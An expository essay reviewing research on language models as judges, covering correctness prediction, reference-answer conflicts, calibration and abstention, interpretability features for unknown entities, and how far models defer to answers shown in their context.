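A model might grade well on familiar questions because it knows the subject, or because it has some private sense of when its own answers are right. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations. They trained two models of similar size, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict whether each of them answered questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The predictor saw both the question and the answer in one condition, and only the question in the other.

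When shown Llama's answers, Qwen predicted their correctness better than Llama did. Qwen also knew more of the material, scoring 83.5% on the test to Llama's 78.3%, and Xiao and colleagues attribute its advantage to this. Hiding the answers removes this advantage, because a predictor that knows the right answer then has nothing to compare it with. With the answers hidden, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness with 78.2% accuracy and Llama predicted its own with 77.6%. If a model had private information about its own correctness, Llama should have done better than Qwen.

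The hidden-answer result is weaker than it looks because Llama answers about 78% of the questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would have scored about the same as both models. Their near-equal scores may mean that neither had learned much. The other condition is better evidence against self-knowledge, because there Qwen judged Llama's answers more accurately than Llama did. Still, Qwen and Llama differ in more than how much they know, so comparing them can't prove that knowledge made the difference, though Xiao and colleagues report similar trends in other model families.

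Xiao and colleagues also measured how much each part of an answer helps predict whether it is correct. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on the past results of eight models. Its predictions were about 72% accurate from the question alone and 79% accurate when it also saw which option the answering model had chosen. They credit the 7-point gain to knowledge of the subject. Seeing the full wording of the answer improved the predictions further, since "I believe the answer is 4" can be more or less likely to be right than a plain "4".

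The predictor did not need to know the right answers to reach 72% accuracy. It had learned which kinds of question models tend to fail, which is a statistical version of the track record that Goldman recommends to his novice. Its accuracy is 22 points better than a coin flip, but when models are right more often than wrong, always predicting a right answer would also beat a coin flip. A track record also can't help a judge choose between two answers to the same question unless the judge knows who gave them. Accuracy fell from 79% to 76% when the answering model's name was removed.

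### When the judge disagrees with the answer key

If a judge compares answers with its own beliefs, those beliefs should interfere with its grading even when the prompt includes an answer key. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference*. They instructed 13 models to grade by the reference answer provided, then replaced that answer with a false one. For a question about the best goalkeeper, the original answer was Gianluigi Buffon. A plausible swap was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, and a random swap was Joyce John II, who is not a footballer.

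Each judge graded two sentences, one that agreed with the original answer and one that agreed with the swapped answer. A judge that follows the swapped reference scores 100%. A judge that rejects everything scores 50%, and a judge that ignores the reference and relies on its knowledge of the original answer scores 0%.

When the reference answers to a set of science questions were swapped at random, GPT-4o's grading score fell from 98.5% to 49.8% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 96.0% to 36.2%. They erred mostly by rejecting answers that matched the swapped reference exactly. Plausible swaps lowered scores less, and GPT-4o still scored 77.1%. When the swapped reference was the judge's own mistaken answer, scores barely fell, so the judges understood the task and could do it when the reference agreed with them.

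The losses were also smaller when the swapped-in person was little known and when the question was about a fact that changes quickly. Lee and colleagues suggest that the judges had weaker beliefs in these cases and were more likely to accept the reference. This would help a judge that doesn't know the subject, provided it has a correct reference answer.

Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference helped only partly. Asking it to reason step by step helped with plausible swaps, but with random ones its loss on the science questions grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points. Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable judges are not safer, and this holds for several of their comparisons between smaller and larger models of the same family. The problem still looks largely fixable, though. GPT-5, the newest model they tested, never lost more than 2.8 points. Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points on the science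 questions, but the version of it that reasons before answering lost only 13.8.

Some of these errors may also not be bad judgement. A judge that does not accept Joyce John II as the best goalkeeper has disobeyed its instructions but is factually correct. Krumdick and colleagues scored their judges against the truth, and when they supplied deliberately flawed references, a few judges rejected the reference and marked the answer correctly. A judge can do this only if it knows the subject well enough to recognise the flaw; otherwise it has to follow or ignore the reference without any way of telling which is right.

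A reference also needs to be one that other correct answers will match. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that judges looking for errors in summaries did worse when given a correct, human-written summary for comparison, because they marked correct sentences as errors. An article can have many good summaries, so a sentence missing from the reference may still be true. The reference helped in an exploratory run on questions with a single correct answer, partly because a correct answer to such a question repeats the reference.

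### Grading against a document

Often the prompt contains a document instead of an answer key, and the judge has to work out what the document supports. If a grader lacks only knowledge, the document should supply it. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces ContextualJudgeBench, a test of this situation with 2,000 pairs of responses, each with a document. The judge must prefer the response that chooses correctly between answering and declining, then the one that stays closer to the document, then the more complete one and finally the more concise one. Each pair appears in both orders and the judge must be right both times, so random choices would score 25%.

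The best of 20 models, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3%. This average understates how well it could tell truth from error, because a quarter of the test is about brevity. On that part, o1 scored 15% for answers and 27% for summaries. When one answer agreed with the document and the other did not, o1 picked the right one 84.4% of the time. For summaries, it did so 59.2% of the time.

When a document does not contain the answer, the judge should choose a response that says so over one that makes something up. o1 did this 48.4% of the time, although it scored 96.0% when the document contained the answer and the refusal was the wrong choice. Skywork-70B, a model trained as a judge, scored 11.2% when the answer was missing and 82.4% when it was present. It evidently chose almost any definite answer over a refusal.

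Missing knowledge cannot explain this failure, because a careful reader could see that the document does not contain the answer. The view is therefore incomplete, since a judge can have everything it needs to answer and still choose badly. A judge may also choose correctly for the wrong reasons. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the explanations that six judges gave for their correct choices. By GPT-4o's assessment, accuracy dropped by about 20 points if a choice counted only when the judge had used the right criterion. That figure is rough because GPT-4o is itself a fallible judge.

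### When checking is easier than answering

One objection to this view is that people often check answers they could not have produced. Someone who cannot solve the equation $x^3 - 4x^2 - 15x - 42 = 0$ can still check that $x = 7$ is a solution, because 343 − 196 − 105 − 42 is 0. Someone who cannot place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another can check a proposed arrangement by looking at 28 pairs of queens. Checking these answers takes a short routine that the checker already knows, without the search or insight needed to find them.

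In these cases the question contains the test. The equation defines what a solution must satisfy, and the rules of chess determine which squares a queen attacks. The checker needs only the question, the candidate answer and the ability to carry out the test.

Proofs are a less clear case. If a proof is written in a formal language, a program such as Lean can check every step, and whoever runs it doesn't need to understand the mathematics. An ordinary proof leaves out steps, and a reader has to know the subject to tell whether the gaps can be filled. A judge without that knowledge may accept a false step because it looks like the true ones.

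A bare fact about an unknown person can't be tested this way. If the question is when Sarah Kim was born and the answer is "Sarah Kim was born on 14 August 1987", nothing in either shows whether the date is right. To check it, the judge needs the date or a record that contains it, and with either it could have answered the question itself. The judge could still catch an advocate who also claims that she finished university in 1995, when she would have been a child, but it will miss a false date that fits everything else in the prompt.

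Most real questions involve both things a judge can work out, like the solution to an equation, and things it has to know already, like a date of birth. A claim about a drug's effect, for example, may rest on a calculation that the judge can redo and on trial results that it cannot check. The judge could find errors in the calculation, but it would rate a sound calculation from invented results as highly as one from real results.

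### Screening answers to unsolved questions

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared how well models answer very hard questions with how well they judge answers to them. Several models answered 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which experts wrote to be as difficult as possible. Each model then judged the other models' answers without seeing the key. The model o3 answered only 20% of the questions correctly, but 65% of its verdicts were right. Accuracy at judging also improved faster than accuracy at answering from o3-mini to o3.

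These two percentages are not directly comparable, because a verdict has only two possible values and random guessing would be right half the time. When most answers are wrong, a judge can also score well by rejecting everything. In the main comparison of screening methods, the published rates imply that 65 of the 500 answers were right, so rejecting all of them would have been correct 87% of the time. The best method was correct 85.4% of the time.

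The answers that a judge accepted are more informative. Nie and colleagues tried both simple requests for a verdict and a three-stage procedure. In the three-stage procedure, the model first guesses what question the answer would fit and compares that question with the real one, then looks for factual and logical errors, and finally judges whether the answer is correct. It repeats each stage three times, and an answer has to pass every time.

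| Screening method | Accepted answers that were right | Right answers that it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 13% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple request | 13% | 91% |
| o3, simple request | 21% | 78% |
| o3, three stages | 31% | 34% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three stages, both must agree | 40% | 25% |

When Claude was simply asked to judge answers, the ones it accepted were hardly more likely to be right than the rest. The strictest method did much better. Its approval multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 4.5, from 65:435 to 2:3, which is slightly more than the registry's report changed the odds in the case of Sarah Kim. Because the models mostly could not answer these questions themselves, this result is evidence against the strictest form of the view. But six out of ten accepted answers were still wrong, and the method rejected three quarters of the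 right ones.

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more questions correctly than o3, but o3 was the better judge when both received a simple request. Judging must therefore depend on something besides knowing the answers. Strictness may be part of it, because a more sceptical judge has an advantage on a test where most answers are wrong.

Nie and colleagues then tested models on 500 unanswered questions from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The most successful model got answers to 15% of them past the three-stage screening. People checked 91 of the 144 questions on which an answer had passed and found correct answers to 10, six of them in mathematics. The share from mathematics is consistent with the view, but mathematics and science made up much of the collection, and ten correct answers are too few to show in which subjects screening works.

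The wrong answers that got through the screening often cited publications that do not exist. Whether a publication exists is a bare fact, like a date of birth. A model that has never come across a title cannot tell whether it is invented or just obscure by reading it more carefully, however many stages the screening has.

### What a stronger model would gain

If this view is right, better models will be able to judge more questions because they know more answers. On the questions they still cannot answer, they should judge no better than weaker models do on the questions those models cannot answer. A rising score on a test of judges would then show only that the model has learned more of the answers.

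The results so far cannot confirm this prediction. In the finance study, GPT-4o answered the questions best, but on the questions each model had failed, it judged slightly worse than Llama 3.3 70B (0.30 against 0.39). This fits the prediction, but the two models failed different questions, and the ones GPT-4o failed are probably harder. The rise from o3-mini to o3 suggests the opposite, but the overall figures combine questions the judge could answer with questions it could not. A fair test would compare an older and a newer judge on questions that both had failed.

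If the prediction is right, it matters most to people who want to use one model to grade a newer and better one. They can try to correct the judge's biases by having experts mark a small sample of the answers and adjusting the judge's other verdicts accordingly. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such correction can reduce the number of expert-marked answers needed by more than half. In the paper's experiments, the reduction was smaller still.

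A stronger model can check answers better when the question gives enough information to test them, because it can follow longer proofs and find subtler contradictions. People who hold the strict form of the view underrate this advantage. For bare facts, the improvement depends on whether the fact was available to learn. A larger model may have learned an obscure date of birth that a smaller one missed, but it cannot learn who will win next year's election from existing text.

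## The view that a model without knowledge should withhold judgement

Some researchers would rather a judge did not pick an answer when it can only guess, as with the winner of next year's election. When the context barely separates the candidate answers, they think the judge should give a low-confidence estimate, decline to choose, or search for more evidence.

Someone can hold this view and still think that arguments and sources often help a judge. The view is about what the judge should do when that help is not enough, and it only works if the judge can tell when that is.

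### When declining beats guessing

Suppose a judge scores +1 for a right choice, −*c* for a wrong one and 0 for declining. If its preferred answer is right with probability *p*, choosing that answer earns on average

$$p - c(1-p)$$

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1+*c*), so the judge should answer above that threshold and decline below it.

In the case of Sarah Kim, the evidence from the registry and the single social media user gave the registry's date a 73% probability of being correct. If the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a right answer (*c* = 1), the threshold is 50%, and the judge should answer because answering gains 0.46 on average. If the penalty is three times the reward (*c* = 3), the threshold is 75%, and the judge should decline because answering on the same evidence loses 0.08 on average.

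A judge often doesn't know how harmful a mistake would be. If it reports "73%" along with the date, users can apply their own thresholds, which is a reason to prefer an estimate to a bare refusal. Searching can be better than either. If a search is sure to settle the question but takes *s* off the judge's score, the judge earns 1 − *s*. With *c* = 1, searching beats answering immediately if *s* is below 0.54, and with *c* = 3, it beats declining if *s* is below 1.

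Many tests of language models give a wrong answer the same score as a blank. Guessing therefore never scores lower than leaving the answer blank, so training a model to do well on these tests encourages it to guess.

Developers ask for something different. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking implies that *c* is above zero but doesn't give its value. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to express neither more nor less confidence than it has and to acknowledge when it does not know something. Claude should also be sceptical of unreliable websites, but trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence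 that it is faulty. In the Model Spec, OpenAI tells models to treat instructions inside documents and tool results as information, not as orders. This protects models from manipulation but doesn't help them decide which of two documents to believe.

The scoring rule depends on *p* being accurate. If *c* = 3 and a judge estimates a 90% chance of being right when the true chance is 60%, its expected score appears to be 0.6 but is actually −0.6. An overconfident judge will therefore answer questions it should decline.

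### Measuring what a model thinks it knows

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced two measures that researchers still use. For one of them, *P(True)*, they had a model answer a question, then showed it the question again with that answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)". The model usually cannot tell whether it wrote the answer, so the task is much like judging someone else's.

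*P(IK)*, short for "probability that I know", is a model's estimate of how likely it is to answer a question correctly, made before anyone has proposed an answer. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to produce this estimate through an extra output. They had it answer each training question 30 times. If 20 of the answers were right, the target for that question was two thirds.

Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, estimated P(True) quite accurately when the prompt contained 20 worked examples, but without examples its estimates were mostly close to 50%. On new trivia questions, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.86. AUROC is the chance that a measure gives a higher score to a random question the model can answer than to a random one it can't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers trained P(IK) only on trivia and tested it on completing stories, the AUROC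 was 0.61. A model judging an unfamiliar kind of question may therefore estimate poorly whether it knows the answer.

P(IK) may also measure how hard a question is for anyone, rather than what this particular model knows. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models, A and B, trained on different texts. On trivia questions that only A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 46% and B's was 41%. On those that only B answered correctly, the averages were 41% for A and 48% for B. P(IK) therefore reflects what the particular model knows, but only slightly. Xiao and colleagues' later comparison of Qwen and Llama supports the same conclusion.

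When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy dropped sharply. The model tended not to pick the new option, even with five examples in the prompt. These were 2022 models without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, but a judge with the same tendency will choose between two bad answers when it should reject both.

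### How documents change confidence

P(IK) rises, as it should, when the context contains the answer. When the 52-billion-parameter model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, its P(IK) was 18%. This rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. The researchers had trained P(IK) only on questions without documents, so the model had not learned from examples to respond to documents this way.

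A judge's confidence should also stay low when a document is irrelevant or false. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with hints for school mathematics problems. Hints taken from other problems lowered P(IK). Hints that led to a wrong result produced a lower P(IK) than correct hints but still partly misled the model.

The results for factual questions are worse. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, had four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer questions from retrieved Wikipedia passages and give their confidence as a percentage. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was more than 40 percentage points. A model with a 40-point gap might, for example, give 90% confidence and be right half the time.

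To find the cause, Liu and colleagues gave two of the models one passage with the correct answer and then added two more passages. Adding irrelevant passages made the models more confident. When the added passages supported a wrong answer, the models chose one of the conflicting answers and reported about the same confidence as when there was no conflict.

The models in the mathematics result were specially trained to produce P(IK), whereas these stated their confidence in words and always had the correct passage as well. Neither comparison covers the hardest case for a judge, in which the model doesn't know the fact and its only document is false. But they suggest that a longer context can make a model more confident without giving it more evidence.

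Liu and colleagues propose that a model should ignore conflicting passages and answer from its stored knowledge, with the same confidence it would have had without them. They trained models on about 2,000 examples that followed this and similar rules, and calibration error fell by 10.9% on questions of the same kind and 8.0% on others. The rule makes sense if the model knows something about the question. In the Sarah Kim case, it would make the judge ignore the difference between a registry and a social media user and go from 73% back to 50%. Conflicting evidence can still favour one side, so a judge that treats every conflict as a tie is underconfident.

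### One number for several kinds of doubt

A judge can be unsure because it lacks a fact, because the question is unclear, or because several answers are acceptable. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, point out that these call for different responses. If the judge lacks a fact, it should decline or search. If the question is unclear, it should ask what the user means. If several answers are acceptable, it can give one of them.

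The researchers wrote 539 questions in three versions each and tested 16 ways of measuring confidence on five models. One question asks for either of the two main factions in the English Civil War, so being unsure which to name is no reason for a model to decline. Each confidence measure was scored by how well it picked out wrong answers for rejection, with 1 for a perfect measure and 0 for a random one. Asking a model to state its confidence scored 0.61 on questions with one right answer, 0.26 on questions with several, and 0.42 when unclear questions were mixed in with the single-answer ones. All 16 measures did worse when lack of knowledge was not the only reason for doubt.

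False premises cause a similar problem. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) asked five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters whether they could answer questions from Reddit, half of which assumed something untrue. This method is a simpler version of P(IK) that needs no training. Its AUROC for telling sound questions from faulty ones was between 0.54 and 0.66, while that of P(True) was at most 0.58. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity reached 0.69 to 0.73, so the models had some information about the faulty premises that their answers did not show.

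Wagner also asked one small model ordinary factual questions about invented and real countries. The model's confidence in its answers separated the two kinds well, with an AUROC of 0.90, because it was less confident about countries it recognised as fictional. This is encouraging for cases like Sarah Kim's, but an invented shop owner with an ordinary name is harder to recognise than an invented country, because there are so few real countries.

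### Features for known and unknown names

If a model hesitates over names it does not know, something inside it should differ between known and unknown names. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Do I Know This Entity?*, using two versions of Google's Gemma 2. They asked the models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, counted it as unknown if the model got them all wrong, and left out the rest. They then looked for the difference with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

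Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. One feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelled "Michael Joordan". The same two features also distinguished the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" from the invented "Turquoise Submarine". The "unknown" features were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff, so they don't respond only to invented names.

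Ferrando and colleagues then changed these features while the smaller model answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline nearly every time. It even declined to answer when asked about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it would normally have declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

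Causing a refusal this way does not prove that the model normally refuses for the same reason, a question that *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) examines. Ferrando and colleagues made a change about twice as large as the model's entire internal signal at that point, which could have effects that the feature never has in normal use. Their better evidence is that the model declined far less often after they removed the "unknown" feature.

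Models also differ in what they do by default. Researchers have described Gemma 2 as declining unless it recognises the name. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports the reverse for Qwen3-1.7B, which answers unless something stops it. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its knowledge cutoff, and no feature marked its made-up answers. The difference between the two models probably comes from the later stages of training. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested whether models recognise people by name. Some models mostly declined to describe people they did not know, while others always produced a confident biography.

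A feature that marks unknown names has limited use for a judge, because a model can know a great deal about a person without knowing the fact in dispute. Ferrando and colleagues excluded names about which a model knew only a little. A judge that relied on the feature could also decline when it had evidence. No model knows Sarah Kim's name, but if a prompt contained two records about her, a judge that declined because of her name alone would ignore them.

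### Recognising a problem and answering anyway

Even a judge that notices a problem may not act on it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of which had more than one reasonable interpretation. The answer to "Who played Annie?", for example, depends on which film the person means. The models knew a fair amount about the subjects, correctly answering an average of 54% of the clear questions and 46% of the ambiguous ones without any documents.

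When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked just to answer, they directly answered more than 95% of the questions in most cases. Even the models that asked for clarification most often, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. With relevant Wikipedia passages in the prompt, the models answered more questions correctly but asked for clarification even less.

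The gap between recognising and acting is real but probably smaller than these figures suggest. Several models also called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous, and a model that calls most questions ambiguous will be right about most of the ambiguous ones even if it cannot tell them from the clear ones. Some of the questions treated as ambiguous also hardly need clarifying. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) gives the example of a question about the Italian government in 1922, which the collection treats as ambiguous because both "Benito Mussolini" and "the Fascists" are correct, although one reply can mention both. All ten models also date from 2025 or earlier.

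Training can make a model better at noticing when the documents leave a question open. For example, if someone asks whether "the language that descended from Common Brittonic" is still spoken, the documents show that Welsh, Breton and Cornish all fit, so the model should ask which one the person means. The small model trained for this in *A Small Model Asks Better* identified such questions more accurately than seven untrained alternatives, some of them much larger.

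Newer and more capable models still choose an answer when they shouldn't. According to *It noticed your question couldn't be answered. Then it answered* (2026), an online summary of recent research, Handler, Bedi and Shah deleted the right option from 500 medical exam questions and gave five leading models the questions with only the wrong options left. The models picked one of these options 55% to 81% of the time. Instructions that stressed safety lowered the average from roughly 70% to 48%. The models presumably knew enough medicine to reject many of the options, so lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the main cause. According to the same summary, training models to reason made them 24% worse on average at declining to answer in AbstentionBench, a 2025 collection of 20 tests.

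### Questions that the material only partly covers

Often the material given to a model answers only part of a question. For example, a student may ask an admissions assistant whether her degree qualifies, what English score she needs and whether her grades are good enough, when the assistant's material covers only two of the three. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, wrote 30 cases like this about UK immigration, international education and software, and ran each one five times on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. The default prompt supplied the material without explaining how to use it. The other prompt added one sentence telling the model to answer only from the material and to say so when the material did not cover part of the question. A judge model then assessed each part of each answer.

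| | Claude Haiku 4.5, default | Claude Haiku 4.5, with instruction | Llama 3.1 8B, default | Llama 3.1 8B, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Covered parts with an unsupported addition | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered parts left unanswered | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

The models can evidently distinguish what the material covers from what it doesn't, since a one-sentence instruction stopped most of the unsupported claims. Mohammadi counted a claim as unsupported even if it was true, and both models probably have some information about UK visas, so the default figures are not error rates. The instruction also led Llama to leave a few covered parts unanswered.

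Both models still tended to make the material sound more definite than it was. According to the material, for example, many job sites prohibit bots, but one answer was an unqualified "no". A stricter judge model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found unsupported additions in 17% of Haiku's covered parts and 19% of Llama's, even with the instruction. Under this judge, the two models no longer differed in overall accuracy with the default prompt. One person wrote all the cases and checked a sample of the verdicts by hand, so the size of the effects is uncertain.

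A similar instruction failed in Wagner's experiments. A model told to check whether a question's premise was true challenged 57% of the sound questions and, according to the online summary, 74% of the faulty ones. A challenge from this model therefore multiplies the odds that the premise is false by only 74/57, or about 1.3. A model can tell whether a text mentions grades just by reading it, but it usually has to know the subject to tell whether a premise is true. Wagner got better results by letting the model challenge a premise only when the classifier of its internal activity also detected a problem, which tripled the share of challenges that were justified.

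The same difference limits how much the instruction could help a judge with a false document. Mohammadi cites an experiment by Setiawan (2026) in which telling small models to abstain worked well when evidence was missing, but not when it was misleading. A false record of Sarah Kim's birth is misleading evidence, because it gives a complete but wrong answer to the question.

### Training a model without the facts

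If stored knowledge makes a model more likely to fill gaps, one solution is to have it store less. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced the names of people, places and organisations in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON184. A model trained on this text can learn grammar and how to draw inferences, but little about Marie Curie, because it rarely sees her name. When someone uses the model, a program replaces the names in the prompt in the same way and restores them in the answer.

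The researchers trained pairs of small models, with up to 3 billion parameters, that differed only in this masking. Without any context, their largest ordinary model answered 40.3% of the questions on a test of factual recall, while its masked counterpart answered 3.8%. When the context contained the relevant facts, the masked model did slightly better, scoring 49.8% compared with the ordinary model's 46.8%.

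The difference was larger when the models had to work from passages found by a search program. On trivia questions, a masked model with 1.7 billion parameters was right 63.4% of the time, compared with 52.8% for its ordinary counterpart. The masked model also declined to answer more often (17% against 10%). When both models could choose whether to search, the masked model searched more and gave fewer answers that the evidence did not support. Its confidence also matched its accuracy better.

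These models come close to being judges with no knowledge of the subject, which other experimenters have to create by inventing people to ask about. Their results suggest that a model can be better at using evidence when it knows fewer facts. These results call for caution because the researchers trained every model further on each test, and all the models are tiny by current standards. The masked model also did better when the search had missed the passage with the answer (a score of 62.7 against 54.3), which is odd for a model that cannot recall facts. Other passages may have contained clues, or guessing may have worked on some questions.

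Masking also removes information that a judge needs. If the program recognised the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights as an organisation, the judge would see only a numbered placeholder. It could not tell that the source was a registry, so it might have no reason to trust that source more than any other organisation. Such a judge also can't notice when a document contradicts something well known.

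### The cost of declining

A judge that always declines makes no errors but provides no useful judgements. Under the scoring rule, declining on 100 questions with a 73% chance of being right gives up 46 points if *c* is 1, while answering all of them loses only 8 points if *c* is 3. Declining too often can therefore do much more damage than answering slightly too often, and a developer who counts only wrong answers will not see that damage.

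The better a model can identify the questions it should decline, the fewer correct answers it has to withhold. Wagner set limits on how often a model could answer unanswerable questions and how often its answers to answerable ones could be wrong. With a single confidence threshold, an 8-billion-parameter model had to withhold 69% of its correct answers to stay within both limits. Adding a second threshold, for an internal signal that a question was answerable, reduced this to 25%. The improvement would probably be smaller on natural questions, because the test questions were fairly easy to sort into answerable and unanswerable. A program that used only their wording reached an AUROC of 0.87.

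Declining may also have a downside. A juror has to return a verdict, and a patient who waits for better evidence goes without the drug. If declining carries a penalty of *a* instead of zero, the threshold falls to (*c* − *a*)/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 3 and *a* = 0.2, it is 70%, so a judge that is 73% sure should now answer.

In many uses, a judge cannot decline. Someone who ranks ten essays needs an order, and someone who trains a model on a judge's preferences needs a preference for each pair. The judge should then pick the more likely answer, even if the difference is small, and the threshold no longer applies. But its verdicts can still include a confidence level. The user can leave out doubtful verdicts, as Khan and colleagues did with their human judges. In training, the user can give a 55% preference less weight than a 95% one.

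Forced choices do the most harm when nobody records that the judge was unsure. Judges that don't know the answer seldom pick at random. Random verdicts would add noise, which tends to average out over many cases. But if judges consistently prefer the longer answer or the one with more citations, a model trained on their verdicts will learn to write longer answers with more citations, whether or not the citations exist.

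## How far a model gives way to an answer it is shown

Models give way more easily to an answer they are shown when they know less about the subject. A judge that has never learned a fact has no answer of its own to compare with the one in its prompt. But models also give up answers they know well, so ignorance can be only part of the cause.

### Documents altered by degrees

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. Each model answered once without help and once with a document that contained the answer. The researchers then altered the answer in the document, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and changed names, for example from Bob Green to Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

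One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 mg. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It switched to the document's figure when that was 30 or 45 mg, but kept its own answer when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

On the other questions too, models followed the document less often when the altered value was further from the original and when they had given their own answer a higher probability. The slope of the second relation ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, depending on the subject and the model. A slope of −0.45 means that a model follows the document 4.5 percentage points less often for every 10-point increase in that probability.

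Even so, models often gave up correct answers. When the model had been right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31% of the time. Both adopted the document's answer in about 90% of the cases where it was right and they had been wrong. These models are more than two years old, so the rates matter less than the two relations.

The news questions come closest to testing models on facts they do not know. They concerned events of March 2024. The models answered only 6% to 11% of them correctly without a document, compared with 91% to 97% when shown a correct one. However, GPT-4o gave its own answers to these questions an average probability of 47%, although only 9% were right. A model that does not know a fact may therefore start with a confident guess instead of treating the possible answers as equally likely. Such a guess could make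 it resist a correct document, but across all six subjects, GPT-4o kept a wrong answer despite seeing a correct document only 4% of the time.

A judge model with no information about olanzapine may still have learned that 300 mg is a large dose for many drugs, but this gives it no basis for preferring 30 mg to 45 mg.

### A formula for giving way

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, describe both effects with one formula. Showing a model a candidate answer moves it away from its prior. For the shown answer against any rival,

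$$\text{final log-odds} = (1+a) \times \text{prior log-odds} + \text{evidence tilt}$$

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so 0 means the two answers are equally likely. The *evidence tilt* is the push an answer gets from being shown. The weight 1 + *a* determines how much of its earlier preference the model keeps.

Bayes' rule has the same form when written in logarithms. For a Bayesian judge, *a* = 0, so the prior has its full weight of 1, and the tilt is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A weight below 1 reduces the prior's influence on the judgment, and a weight of 0 removes it.

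Kawada and Kellis measured the weight that models give their prior on arithmetic problems such as 4 × 28 + 15. They recorded the probability that a model gave to the right answer and to several wrong ones, showed it one of these values as the output of a tool or as a remark by the user, and recorded the probabilities again. The weight is the slope of the final log-odds against the prior log-odds. It was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models they tested this way, so every model gave its prior too little weight. In 51 further combinations of model and subject, the weight was between 0.13 and 0.69.

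To see the effect of a low weight, suppose a model gives the shown answer a prior probability of 0.1 and its rival 0.6, and the tilt is 2. The prior log-odds are ln(0.1/0.6) = −1.79. With a weight of 0.4, the final log-odds are 0.4 × (−1.79) + 2 = 1.28, which is odds of 3.6 in favour of the shown answer. With a weight of 1, the final log-odds are 0.21, or odds of 1.2. The table gives the odds for some other priors. All its figures are illustrations, not measurements.

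| Prior of the shown answer | Prior of its rival | Final odds, weight 1 | Final odds, weight 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| equal | equal | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 44 | 15 |

In the first row, a Bayesian judge keeps an answer that it was 99% sure of, while a judge that gives its prior a weight of 0.4 abandons it. In the third row, the judge starts with no preference (its prior log-odds are 0), so the weight has no effect, and how readily it accepts the answer it is shown depends only on the tilt. Discounting the prior can therefore harm only a judge that starts with a preference.

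Such a judge is not credulous if its tilt matches the source's reliability. If a registry picks the correct one of two possible birth dates 80% of the time, it justifies a tilt of ln 4, or about 1.39. A judge with this tilt would be 80% sure of the registry's date, as it should be, even though it knows nothing about Sarah Kim. With a tilt of 7, it would be 99.9% sure, which the registry's accuracy does not justify.

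The tilts that Kawada and Kellis measured on arithmetic ranged from 7 to 36. Some tilt is reasonable, because a faulty calculator could show any of thousands of wrong numbers and would seldom show the particular one the model sees. If a source is right half the time and its mistakes are spread evenly over 1,000 wrong values, the correct tilt is about 7. But a tilt of 36 multiplies the odds by about four million billion, and no ordinary source is that reliable. The tilt also depends on where the answer appears to come from, since models accept a tool's output more readily than a user's opinion.

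### When the prior is wrong or missing

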